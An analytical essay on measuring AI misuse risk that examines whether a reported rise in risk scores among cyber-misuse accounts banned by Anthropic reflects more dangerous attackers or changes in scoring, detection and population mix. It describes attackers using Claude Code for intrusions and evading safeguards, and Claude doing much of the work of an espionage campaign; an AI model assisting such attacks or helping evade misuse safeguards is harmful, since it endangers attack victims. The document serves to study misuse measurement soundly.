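# Telling a real rise in AI misuse risk from a change in how it is measured

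## A misuse risk score that rose from 33% to 56%

Companies that offer AI models to the public ban accounts that use them for hacking, fraud and other harm, and some publish what they found, often as a collection of cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases show what attackers have managed to do, but they are a poor guide to whether attackers in general are becoming more dangerous, because they were chosen for being notable.

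A misuse risk score is a number that a company gives an account to rate how concerning its misuse of an AI model is. If every account has one, the company can compare scores from one half-year to the next. A rise may mean that attackers have become more dangerous, but scores would also rise if the company graded more harshly, got better at finding the worst offenders, or faced a different group of attackers. Researchers in education, medicine and criminology have long dealt with the same problem (recorded crime rises when more victims go to the police), and many of the tools for separating the explanations come from those fields.

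In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, among accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, the share scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to about 56% between the first and second halves of a single year.

### Which accounts Anthropic studied

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber parts of its usage policy. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team. It banned more accounts than these over the year, but the paper includes only those whose records had enough detail to map the attacker's methods onto MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of such methods.

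ATT&CK is a public database of what attackers do to computer systems. The American non-profit MITRE maintains it and sorts these actions into tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or stealing data, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims, such as phishing.

For each account, Anthropic wrote a summary of the activity it had observed, extracted the tactics and techniques from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. An attacker therefore appears in the data only if Anthropic caught the account and the account left a detailed enough record. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, and they do not explain how they treated one person who ran several accounts.

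### How the score works

The AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What feeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the attacker's intent is; technical sophistication; signals from threat intelligence; steps the account took to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model is able to enable the harm requested; how risky the interface is |
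| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers; investigators' assessment of actual or potential consequences |

In computer security, "vulnerability" usually means a weakness in the victim's system, but in ARiES it concerns the model and what it can contribute. The interface matters because some ways of using Claude allow more automation than a chat window. The highest scores go to the API, which lets other software call the model, and to agentic coding tools such as Claude Code, which let the model run commands and edit files itself. The safety classifiers in the impact part are automatic systems that rate activity for signs of particular harms.

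Claude grades technical sophistication. It examines the attacker's prompts and tool use to judge how much expertise the work required, how skilled the operator was, whether the tools were custom-made or off the shelf, and how deep the capability went. The text does not specify which version of Claude did the grading or whether the version changed during the year.

When Guru and colleagues removed this component from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical ranking). This is decent evidence that Claude's grading did not create the group of highest-risk accounts. It is weaker evidence about the rise over time, because the rise depends on how many accounts score above a fixed threshold, and a fair number of accounts near the threshold can cross it while the overall ranking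 stays almost the same. The check also did not test how the classifiers and human investigators affected the results.

Guru and colleagues deliberately added the three parts instead of multiplying them. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which cases deserve defenders' attention, and they give two scenarios in which multiplying would hide such a case. In the first, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread between machines. The product is zero because there is no malicious intent. In the second, someone with obvious malicious intent builds working malware, but there is no sign yet of a victim. If we invent scores of 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact in this second case,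 the product is 0 and the sum is 60.

Because the score is a sum, it measures how concerning a case is but does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Five more points for the interface also raise the total as much as five more points for damage done, so a rise in the total does not show which part rose. Guru and colleagues do not break the three parts down by period in the text.

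### The rise and how Anthropic worded it

Guru and colleagues compared the first six months of the study (the early half) with the second six (the late half). They sorted scores into four tiers: low, medium, high and critical. The medium-or-higher share of accounts rose from 33.5% in the early half to 56.1% in the late half, an increase of 22.6 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.7. Most accounts were low risk in the early half and medium risk in the late half. The mean score across the whole year was 46.8.

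A difference this large can't plausibly be due to chance, so something systematic differs between the halves. If each half held 416 accounts, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points either way. Even a split of 100 and 732 accounts would widen it only to about 10. These margins assume that the accounts are independent, so they are too narrow if some people ran many accounts.

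Anthropic's own explanations of the rise vary in confidence. The company's shorter announcement, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), describes "evidence consistent with AI being used to help increase the threat level" of attackers, which allows for other explanations. The heading over the same passage, "How AI makes attackers more dangerous", states the claim as fact. In the longer report, Guru and colleagues concede that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed to this increase", without estimating by how much. They argue that detection doesn't explain all of it, because attackers increasingly asked for help with operations inside networks they had already entered. The trade publication Help Net Security used the stronger claim in its headline, *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

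### Verizon's reading of nearly the same data

About two weeks before Anthropic's report came out, the American telecoms company Verizon published an analysis of most of the same accounts in the 2026 edition of its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR). The analysis, written in collaboration with Anthropic, covers 793 accounts from March 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic later added a twelfth month for its own report, which brought the number to 832.

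Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) sounds much calmer, concluding that "AI's primary impact is currently operational". Verizon means that attackers use AI to automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect, and that AI has not yet opened up new or rare kinds of attack.

The main evidence is a measure of rarity that Verizon built from ATT&CK. In ATT&CK, MITRE lists known malicious software and offensive security tools along with the techniques each one uses, so Verizon could count how many tools already perform each technique that the banned accounts asked about. The median was 55 tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known tool or none. Verizon also compared the accounts with its own records of security incidents. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining initial access, yet the percentage of incidents that began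 with phishing had barely changed over several years. This suggested to Verizon that AI help may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data.

The rarity measure cannot capture techniques missing from ATT&CK, because Anthropic had already mapped everything onto that catalogue. Verizon acknowledges that "rare" here means uncommon within the existing list. It also warns that AI is changing so fast that the assessment might be out of date by publication.

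The two readings conflict less than their tone suggests. Verizon assessed how unusual the techniques were across all eleven months, while Anthropic assessed how concerning the accounts were and whether that changed. An attacker who can run a well-known technique against a hundred networks instead of two has become more dangerous without doing anything new. Verizon also lists the number of actors with a higher-risk profile among the things the industry should track, so its "operational" verdict doesn't contradict the trend that Anthropic reported two weeks later.

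Verizon does report two facts that matter a lot for interpreting that trend. The first is that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts, so at most seven, were rated high or critical. Almost every account rated "medium or higher" was therefore rated medium. The rise from 33% to 56% came from a larger share of accounts being rated medium rather than low, since far too few were rated high or critical to have produced it.

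The other is Verizon's description of the rating. According to Verizon, Anthropic rates risk using signals such as the number of detection hits, technical sophistication and the platform used. Guru and colleagues list classifier scores as an ingredient of ARiES, but not the number of detection hits. Perhaps Verizon was simplifying, or Anthropic was using an earlier version of the rating. If hits do count, a company that adds detectors will record more hits for the same behaviour, and its scores will rise.

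### What the published text leaves open

The text of Anthropic's report does not give the scores that separate one tier from the next, the number of accounts in each half, or the spread of the scores. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the underlying score rose a lot or a little.

Suppose, for illustration, that scores in each half follow bell curves of the same width. To move the medium-or-higher share from 33.5% to 56.1%, the whole curve has to shift upward by about 0.58 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). That is about 6 points on the 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 10 points, and nearly 12 if it is 20. Six points is less than a fifth of what the threat part alone can contribute, and a moderate change in how graders treat one or two ingredients could plausibly produce it. A 12-point shift would be harder to explain that way. The change in share looks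 dramatic partly because the line between low and medium falls near the middle of the scores, where a small shift moves many accounts across it.

It is also unclear from the text whether one scorer scored all the accounts at one time. "Scorer" here means everything that turns an account's record into a score: the classifiers, the AI graders, the human investigators and the scoring rules. Guru and colleagues call ARiES a new methodology, which suggests they may have applied it retrospectively to the whole year's accounts. That would be only partly reassuring, because some of the inputs, such as the classifier scores and the investigators' assessments, could still date from the time of each ban. A single formula, applied on a single day, would then be adding up judgements made many months apart by different classifiers and by people with different levels of experience.

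### Four explanations for the same rise

The rise may reflect a real change, in which the same kinds of attackers, caught in the same way and scored by the same standard, did more dangerous things with AI in the late half than in the early half. AI models improved over the year, which could have caused this change by giving the same attacker more help. Most readers will take the headline figure to mean this.

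Scoring drift is a change over time in the score that the same record would receive. Anthropic might have retrained a classifier, or switched to a newer version of Claude that recognises sophisticated malware more readily. Human investigators' scoring can drift too. In November 2025, during the late half, Anthropic reported on a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude Code had carried out much of the work, and which later received the maximum score of 100. An investigator who had just worked on that case might well be more suspicious of the next ambiguous account, or might instead see an ordinary malware author as less serious by comparison.

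A change in detection can alter the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher even when scoring stays the same, because it changes which misusing accounts the company finds and has enough detail to include. Suppose, as an invented example, that the early half contains 1,000 accounts, of which 335 are medium or higher and 665 are low. In the late half, the same 1,000 attackers return and behave as before, but the company focuses on serious cases and misses 403 of the low-risk ones. Among the 597 accounts it catches, the medium-or-higher share is 56.1%, up from 33.5%. Detection changes can also lower the share. A new classifier that catches hundreds of amateurs would do so, and could hide a real increase in danger. Anthropic's concession about better detection therefore does not by itself establish that the true rise was smaller than the reported one.

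The remaining explanation is a change in the population mix, meaning the proportions of different kinds of attacker, tool or target among the accounts studied. If the late half has a larger share of professional criminals and a smaller share of bored teenagers, the average goes up even if no individual attacker has changed. The mix of tools could matter in the same way. Across the year, 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, and agentic coding tools get the most interface points, so a move towards Claude Code between the halves would tend to raise scores automatically. However, Guru and colleagues report that accounts restricted to the chat interface, the API or coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, which counts against the tool explanation.

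Several of these explanations can be true together, so the useful question is how many of the 22.6 points each accounts for. They also overlap somewhat. A change in detection often changes the mix of attackers in the data, because the company has begun to catch a different sort. The mix can also change because different people have started misusing Claude. If organised criminals really did take up Claude in large numbers in late 2025, defenders have good reason to worry, even though AI may not have made any individual criminal more capable.

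### Different accounts in each half

As far as anyone can tell from the data, the attackers in the early half are different from those in the late half. Statisticians call such data a repeated cross-section, which samples different individuals in each period, whereas a panel follows the same individuals over time. A hospital has a repeated cross-section if it compares the patients it admitted in January with those it admitted in July, and a panel if it measures the same hundred patients in both months.

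With a panel, Anthropic could subtract each attacker's early score from their late score and average the differences. Traits that stay constant, such as long-standing skill or a preference for certain targets, would affect both scores and largely cancel out. The mix of attackers would change only if people left the panel. With a repeated cross-section, Anthropic can only subtract the early group's average from the late group's, so any difference in who belongs to the groups also affects the result.

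Banning more or less rules out a panel. Accounts enter the data because Anthropic has shut them down, so they have no later behaviour to score, and an attacker who returns under another name will normally be counted as a new person. Investigators could sometimes link old and new accounts, but that sample would be unrepresentative, since it would include only attackers who came back and were careless enough for Anthropic to recognise them. Even a perfect panel would not remove scoring drift, because a harsher grader in the late half would raise every attacker's second score.

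## What "more dangerous" means

An attacker can become more dangerous by learning new skills, choosing targets where an attack does more harm, or getting better tools. A population of attackers can also become more dangerous because more dangerous people join it. The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% could come from any of these changes, and only some of them would mean that AI has made anyone more dangerous.

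### Threat, capability and uplift

*Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) defines a threat as "a person or organization that intends to cause harm", and its fuller definition adds some level of capability. Other security writers use the word for events. In the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US government's standards institute, a threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, and the adversaries behind it have capabilities, intent and targets. Anthropic scores accounts, so defining a threat as a person or group fits its data.

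Capability is what an attacker could do, which can differ a lot from what the attacker has done. Mateski and colleagues describe eight threat levels and note that an attacker at the lowest level may reach the same objective as one at the highest, but only through an unprotected system, good timing or luck. Intent and targeting can also change separately from capability. For example, a criminal who switches from robbing online shops to extorting hospitals becomes more dangerous even with the same skills.

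Uplift is a comparison. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic defines it as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. For an attacker whom Anthropic bans before there is a victim, the natural extension is the harm that the attacker could have caused. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn the idea into a ratio:

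$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

The people without AI still have search engines and ordinary software, so the ratio measures what AI adds to those tools. A ratio of 1 means AI adds nothing. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has turned an incapable person into a viable threat.

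*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of "uplift": the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute concentrates on bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next. OpenAI's usage is the easiest to confuse with a trend in misuse scores, because both compare an earlier time with a later one.

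Suppose an attacker can break into two networks a month alone and ten with Claude, in both halves of the year. The uplift is fivefold, but the trend is flat. Now suppose another attacker goes from two networks a month to ten after a lot of practice, and could have managed ten without Claude. The trend is steep, even though Claude provides no uplift in the second half. All 832 accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude, so the data include no attackers without AI for comparison.

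### Five claims behind one percentage

Someone who reads that the medium-or-higher share rose might come away believing any of these:

1. The average attacker whom Anthropic caught is more dangerous.
2. The average attacker, caught or not, is more dangerous.
3. The number of dangerous attackers has grown.
4. A given attacker can do more harm than before.
5. AI is the reason that this attacker can do more harm.

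The share bears most directly on the average caught attacker and is a particularly poor guide to the number of dangerous attackers, because a share can rise while the number behind it falls. Suppose that 600 of the 832 accounts belonged to the early half and 232 to the late half. The share would rise exactly as reported, but the number of accounts at medium or higher would drop from 201 to 130. If each half had the same number of accounts, the number at medium or higher would rise from about 139 to 233. It rises only if the late half has more than about 311 accounts.

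Guru and colleagues list growth in the number of attackers using AI among their key findings. They may well be right, but showing this requires counts for each half. Even good counts would cover only the accounts that Anthropic banned and could document, so they would rise if Anthropic hired more investigators.

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) distinguished between use and uplift, calling AI's impact on the cyber threat uneven in both. In May 2025, it forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027, mainly by improving existing techniques. A larger volume could come from new attackers or from the same attackers working faster, and only the latter would make the fourth claim true.

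### From the rise to its cause

Guru and colleagues infer AI's role from the percentages in a single step, writing that the jump "suggests that AI is helping attackers conduct increasingly sophisticated cyber operations". Researchers in educational and medical testing have a method for breaking down such inferences. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to the measurement theorist Michael Kane's framework, divides the path from a test to a decision into four inferences. The tester turns an observation into a score, takes the score to reflect performance in the test setting, takes it to reflect performance in the real world, and acts on it. Each inference rests on assumptions that someone can check.

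In Anthropic's case, the argument depends on about six premises. For each premise, the right-hand column gives the strongest claim we can make if it and all the premises above it hold.

| Premise | What would break it | Claim reached |
|---|---|---|
| The rise is too large to be chance | Very few accounts, or a few people running many of them | Scores of caught accounts really rose |
| The same record would get the same score in both halves | A retrained classifier, a new AI grader, stricter investigators | The records themselves changed |
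| A higher score means that an attacker can do more harm | Points for things that do not add to harm | The average caught attacker is more dangerous |
| Anthropic caught and documented a similar slice of attackers in both halves | New detectors, or a shift of effort towards serious cases | The average attacker is more dangerous |
| The mix of attackers stayed the same | Skilled groups arriving, amateurs leaving | An attacker of a given kind can do more |
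| Without AI, these attackers would not have improved as much | Practice, better free hacking tools, help from other criminals | AI caused the increase |

NIST's handbook makes a point similar to the second premise. It calls an assessment repeatable if an organisation can do it again later in a way that is comparable with the earlier one, and says that repeatability lets the organisation identify trends.

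*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for testing the last premise. A well-scoped causal claim should name the population, the access to AI that researchers assigned, the estimated change in a human outcome, the comparison condition and the study period. Anthropic can fill in the population and the period, but nobody assigned access to Claude, and the comparison is with earlier attackers who also had it. The template is meant for randomised trials, which no company could run on real criminals, so a claim that doesn't fit it can still be true. But the evidence that AI is the cause must then come from something other than the rise in the share.

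The least skilled attackers in Anthropic's data used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small gap that the company attributes to AI doing the technical work. Guru and colleagues add that 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago. This is a rough comparison with attackers who had no AI, and it points towards uplift. The evidence would be more convincing if the records showed that the attackers had carried out the techniques, which is much harder than asking Claude for help with them, and if someone other than Claude had graded the attackers' skill.

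Supporting each premise separately may still not be enough. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two sound studies can fail to support a combined conclusion, because the first may establish something different from what the second starts with. Suppose a good trial found that novices write malware three times as fast with Claude as with a search engine. Adding this result to Anthropic's percentages would not complete the argument, because the trial studied different people from those Anthropic banned and measured writing speed rather than the misuse risk score. Someone would still have to show that faster malware writing moved accounts from low to medium.

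### Why chance is a poor explanation

The first premise is the safest of the six. The margin of error of about 7 points either way, for halves of 416 accounts each, is roughly twice the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a purely random gap), which is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.335 \times 0.665}{416} + \frac{0.561 \times 0.439}{416}} \approx 0.034,$$

or about 3.4 percentage points. The observed difference of 22.6 points is more than six times as large. If nothing had changed between the halves, luck would produce a gap this big less than once in a billion tries.

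The margin of error would be wider if some people ran many accounts, but chance could explain the difference only in an extreme case. The average person would need to have run about twelve accounts, all with the same score, for the standard error to reach 11.5 points. A 22.6-point difference would then only just be significant at the usual 5% level.

Ruling out chance does not support the other premises. A stricter grader or a new detector would produce a difference just as statistically significant, and a larger dataset would make that difference more significant.

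### What the cut-off hides

The medium-or-higher share records which side of a line each account falls on and discards how far away it is. The estimate of a shift of about 0.58 standard deviations fills that gap by assuming bell curves (normal distributions) of the same width. In the early half 33.5% of accounts were above the line, which puts the line 0.426 standard deviations above the mean. In the late half 56.1% were above it, which puts the line 0.154 standard deviations below the mean. The mean has therefore moved by

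$$0.426 + 0.154 = 0.58 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

A shift of that size can change a share by at most 22.8 points, and only if the line lies midway between the two means. Anthropic's 22.6-point change is almost the maximum. If only 2% of early accounts had been above the line, the same shift would have raised the share to 7%, an increase of only 5 points even though the share more than tripled.

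*Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs* (Holland, 2002) distinguishes two ways of comparing sets of test scores. The vertical distance is the difference in the percentage above a given score, such as Anthropic's 22.6 percentage points. The horizontal distance is the difference between the scores at the same percentile, such as the gap between the two medians. Anthropic could calculate horizontal distances from its own data without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Publishing the median and quartiles for each half would settle most of the uncertainty about how far the scores moved.

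Until then, a shift near 6 points looks more likely than one near 12, because Verizon found that fewer than 1% of accounts were rated high or critical. With a mean of 46.8, two equal halves and a standard deviation of 20 (the 12-point case), the high tier would have to start at about 95, leaving only five points for high and critical combined. With a standard deviation of 10 (the 6-point case), it could start at about 71. This reasoning assumes that the bell curves are roughly right and that Verizon used the same tiers.

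The bell curves may not be right, though, and a share can rise even when the mean stays the same. Eduwonkette (2008), in *Why We Shouldn’t Rely on Passing Rates to Measure Academic Achievement*, gives an example from New York State's English tests. The average score was 661 in both 2007 and 2008, yet the proportion of pupils counted as proficient rose from 68% to 71%. The same could happen with a change as large as Anthropic's. Suppose the cut-off is 50 and, in the early half, 66 of 100 accounts score 45 and the other 34 score 60. In the late half, 44 score 40 and 56 score 58. The share above the cut-off rises from 34% to 56%, but the mean is 50.1 both times.

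### Who exists, who gets caught and how the scorer rates them

The premises about attackers, detection and scoring fit into one formula. Sort misusing accounts into kinds according to what they do with AI. For each kind $k$ in period $t$, let $N$ be the number of accounts that exist, $C$ the chance that the company catches one and has enough detail to include it, and $M$ the chance that the scorer rates a caught account medium or higher. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of medium-or-higher accounts of that kind. The observed share adds these products up and divides by everyone caught:

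$$\text{share}_t = \frac{\sum_k N_{k,t}\, C_{k,t}\, M_{k,t}}{\sum_k N_{k,t}\, C_{k,t}}$$

A change in any of the three can produce the same result. The table uses invented numbers for two kinds of attacker, with the serious kind first in each cell.

| What changes | Accounts that exist | Chance of getting caught | Chance of medium or higher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 and 700 | 40% and 40% | 80% and 14% | 34% |
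| Who exists | 640 and 360 | 40% and 40% | 80% and 14% | 56% |
| Who gets caught | 300 and 700 | 40% and 10% | 80% and 14% | 56% |
| How the scorer rates them | 300 and 700 | 40% and 40% | 94% and 40% | 56% |

If a company publishes only the final column, outsiders can't tell the last three rows apart. Better detection changes the share only when it improves more for some kinds of attacker than for others. If the company doubled its chance of catching every kind, the numerator and the denominator would both double and the share would stay the same.

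Even if we knew that only the number of existing accounts had changed, we would not know whether anyone had become more capable. The numbers would be the same whether 340 minor attackers became serious ones or they quit and 340 serious ones took their place.

### When the score rises and the attacker stays the same

If more professional criminals started using Claude in the late half, the share would rise even if no one became more capable. Their victims would be no worse off if the professionals were already running the same attacks with their own tools or a rival company's model. They may have switched because Claude makes them faster, which would be real uplift, but the rise would mostly reflect how many professionals switched and would be a poor measure of how much each gained.

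Suppose a man asks Claude in the early half for a program that steals passwords from a company's network, and the program crashes. In the late half he opens a new account and sends the same requests, word for word, to a newer version of Claude, and this time the program works. One part of Anthropic's score covers "the model's capacity to enable the requested harm", so his score can rise, say from 46 to 52, moving him into the medium tier.

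An attacker may well be more dangerous when a more capable model gives him a working password stealer instead of a broken one. If his own skill hasn't changed, the extra danger comes from the model and is real uplift. But his higher risk score isn't independent evidence of that uplift. The scorer gave him more points because the model had become more capable, so citing those points to show that more capable models make attackers more dangerous is circular. The score might rise just as much if he never managed to run the program, or if he could have downloaded an equally good one for free, and in either case there would be no uplift. Stolen passwords, or a record of how long the break-in took, would be independent evidence.

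Guru and colleagues have this problem when they treat the score as a measure of uplift. They found that technical sophistication correlates only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and concluded that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an attacker gets. But the rest of the score includes the clarity of the attacker's intent, attempts to evade detection and the riskiness of the interface, none of which measures the difference AI makes to an attacker. The correlation shows only that skill is a weak predictor of the rest of the score, so it is still an open question whether skilled attackers gain more or less from AI than amateurs.

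Evasion can also raise scores when attackers are reacting to tighter safeguards. NIST calls it "threat shifting" when attackers change their timing, targets, resources or methods in response to safeguards. If Anthropic tightens its safeguards halfway through the year and the same attackers begin to disguise their requests and spread them over several accounts, their scores rise because evasion earns points. They may deserve some of those points because attackers who hide well are harder to stop, but AI has not given them any new capability.

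## Whether the score means the same thing in both periods

If a bathroom scale starts reading two kilograms too heavy in July, it still shows the right difference between two people weighed on the same day, but someone whose weight hasn't changed since January will seem to have gained two kilograms. The scale lacks measurement invariance, the term psychologists and educational testers use when equal true levels give the same distribution of scores in every group or period. Anthropic's comparison of its early and late halves depends on this property.

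Invariance can fail even without scoring drift. The man with the password stealer scored higher in the late half only because the model had improved. His higher score may be right if the score should measure the danger he poses with Claude's help, but it is an error if the score should measure only what he brings to an attack without that help. Anyone who tests for invariance therefore has to decide which trait the score should measure.

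### The formal definition

The usual definition comes from a 1993 paper by the psychometrician William Meredith, and Roger Millsap's 2011 textbook on measurement invariance builds on it. For two periods, it is

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ t) = F(X \mid \xi = y),$$

where $X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the true level of the trait, $t$ is the period and $F$ is the distribution of scores. In words, once we know how dangerous an attacker is, learning when Anthropic caught him should tell us nothing more about his score. Attackers can be far more dangerous in one half than in the other without violating the definition. Scores can also be noisy, as long as the noise follows the same pattern in both halves.

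*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies the definition to personality tests that researchers give to language models. If a model's answers relate to extraversion differently from a person's, a model that scores higher than a person isn't necessarily more extraverted. The paper treats invariance as necessary for valid comparisons between populations.

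Invariance isn't enough, since a scorer that gave every account 50 points would be invariant and useless. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in AI graders. They compared how graders reacted to edits that should not affect the verdict and to small edits that should. Graders that were stable under the irrelevant edits (0.945 on the paper's measure) responded much less reliably to the relevant ones (0.319). If Claude's grading of technical sophistication has the same weakness, it could be stable all year and still miss a real increase in skill.

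### Four levels of invariance

Most tests of invariance start from a factor model, which treats each part of a score as a noisy reflection of one hidden trait:

$$x = \tau + \lambda \xi + \varepsilon$$

$x$ is the score on one part, such as threat or impact. The intercept $\tau$ is the number of points an account gets when its true level is zero, the loading $\lambda$ is the number of points added by each extra unit of the true level, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance. Each level in the table has all the requirements of the level above it, plus one more.

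| Level | What must be the same in both periods | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which parts reflect the trait | Only the general structure of the score |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait goes with other things, such as the number of techniques an attacker uses |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The average level of the trait |
| Strict | Also the amount of random error | The spread of the raw scores, and the share above a cut-off |

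Comparing averages requires equal intercepts because the average score on a part can rise for two reasons. If the loading stays the same, the change is

$$\bar{x}_{\text{late}} - \bar{x}_{\text{early}} = (\tau_{\text{late}} - \tau_{\text{early}}) + \lambda\,(\bar{\xi}_{\text{late}} - \bar{\xi}_{\text{early}}).$$

Anthropic can calculate the left side. The right side contains two unknowns, the change in the intercept and the change in the attackers. Unless Anthropic assumes that the intercept did not change, it cannot draw a definite conclusion from the average about how the attackers changed.

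Anthropic's headline figure is a share above a cut-off, so it technically needs the strict level, but extra noise is a minor worry here in practice. If scores follow a bell curve and noisier grading widens their standard deviation from 10 points to 12 without changing the average, the medium-or-higher share would rise from 33.5% to only about 36%. No amount of extra noise could push the share past 50% while the average stayed below the cut-off, whereas a change in an intercept could easily do so.

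### Unchanged attackers and a stronger model

Suppose the same kinds of attackers make the same requests in both halves of the year, and Anthropic catches and grades them in the same way. The only difference is that Anthropic releases a stronger model at midyear. The vulnerability part of the score includes the model's capacity to enable the harm, so every account in the second half gets a few extra points on that part. In the factor model, with the attacker's own capability as the trait, the intercept of the vulnerability part has risen.

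The published rise in the share corresponds to a shift of about 0.58 standard deviations. Assuming a standard deviation of 10 points, 5.8 extra points would produce the whole rise. With two halves of equal size and the published mean of 46.8, the average would go from 43.9 to 49.7 and the cut-off would be about 48.2. The vulnerability part is worth up to 35 points, so the stronger model would have to add about a sixth of that. An extra 3 points would raise the share to 45%, which would account for about half of the published increase.

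A stronger model probably wouldn't add the same number of points to every account. The old model could already write a decent phishing email, so an attacker who wanted only that would gain nothing, but one with more ambitious requests might gain a lot. If the more capable attackers also make the more ambitious requests, the new model raises the loading of the vulnerability part, and invariance already fails at the metric level.

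The intercept could also have fallen. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic has introduced safeguards on its most capable models that block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, in real time. If such safeguards took effect during the study period, a more capable model may have enabled less harm in practice, and the vulnerability part could then hide part of a real increase in danger. Comparing the averages of the three parts between the two halves would show whether the vulnerability part changed at all.

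### How researchers test for invariance

Anthropic has the part scores for every account, so its analysts could run the standard test. They would first fit the factor model to both halves at once, letting the loadings and intercepts differ. They would then force the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts as well, checking how much worse the model fits at each step. If equal intercepts make the fit much worse, at least one part has changed in a way that a change in the attackers cannot explain.

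The traditional criterion is a chi-square test of the loss of fit. In large samples it rejects invariance over trivial differences, and in small ones it can miss serious differences. Many researchers therefore follow Cheung and Rensvold's 2002 rule of thumb and accept the stricter model if the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by no more than 0.01. Critics object that such thresholds come from simulations of particular models and may be too strict or too lax for others. A fit index also doesn't show how much a violation matters. Anthropic's analysts could measure this directly by calculating how many of the 22.6 percentage points a changed intercept could produce.

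The test would be weak with only three parts. A factor model with one trait and three parts fits the correlations in each half perfectly for almost any data, so the configural level can hardly be tested. Equal loadings and equal intercepts add only two testable restrictions each. The analysts would learn more by using the ingredients of each part separately.

A failed test doesn't always rule out a comparison. Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén showed in 1989 that researchers can use partial invariance, letting the faulty parts differ between groups and comparing the groups on the rest. If only the vulnerability intercept had changed, Anthropic could estimate the change in attackers from threat and impact. But the published percentages still wouldn't be comparable, because the total score would include the inflated vulnerability points.

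### Choosing what to hold fixed

Educational testers apply a version of the same idea to single questions. Under item response theory, the chance that a pupil answers a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able pupils from two groups have different chances of getting it right. For misuse accounts, yes-or-no features could take the place of questions, such as whether the attacker tried to hide malware from antivirus software. A feature would show DIF if attackers in the late half were more likely to have it than equally dangerous attackers in the early half.

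Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the answers, so if every pupil became one unit more able and every question one unit harder, the answers would be the same. To link the two scales, testers therefore need anchor items, which they assume work identically in both groups. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide DIF in some items and falsely indicate it in others.

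In the stronger-model example, suppose the average vulnerability score rises by 5.8 points while the threat and impact scores stay the same, and that one unit of danger adds one point to each score. Two analysts who chose different anchors would draw opposite conclusions from these numbers.

| Anchor | Change in the attackers | Change in the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and impact | None | The same attacker gets 5.8 more points for vulnerability |
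| Vulnerability | 5.8 units more dangerous | The same attacker gets 5.8 fewer points for threat and 5.8 fewer for impact |

Both accounts fit the averages perfectly. Most people would prefer the one in which only one part changed, and some statistical methods formalise that preference. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) deals with international school tests in which perhaps no question works the same way in every country. Its method assumes that each question works normally in most countries and estimates the exceptions along with the rankings.

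This assumption is risky for misuse scores because a new version of Claude could affect several parts of the score at once. Besides enabling more harm, it might recognise sophisticated work more readily when it grades attackers, and its more polished malware might lead investigators to expect worse consequences. If most parts drift upward together, a method based on the majority will attribute the drift to more dangerous attackers and treat the few steady parts as faulty. Correcting this mistake requires evidence from outside the scores, such as old cases that the company scores again.

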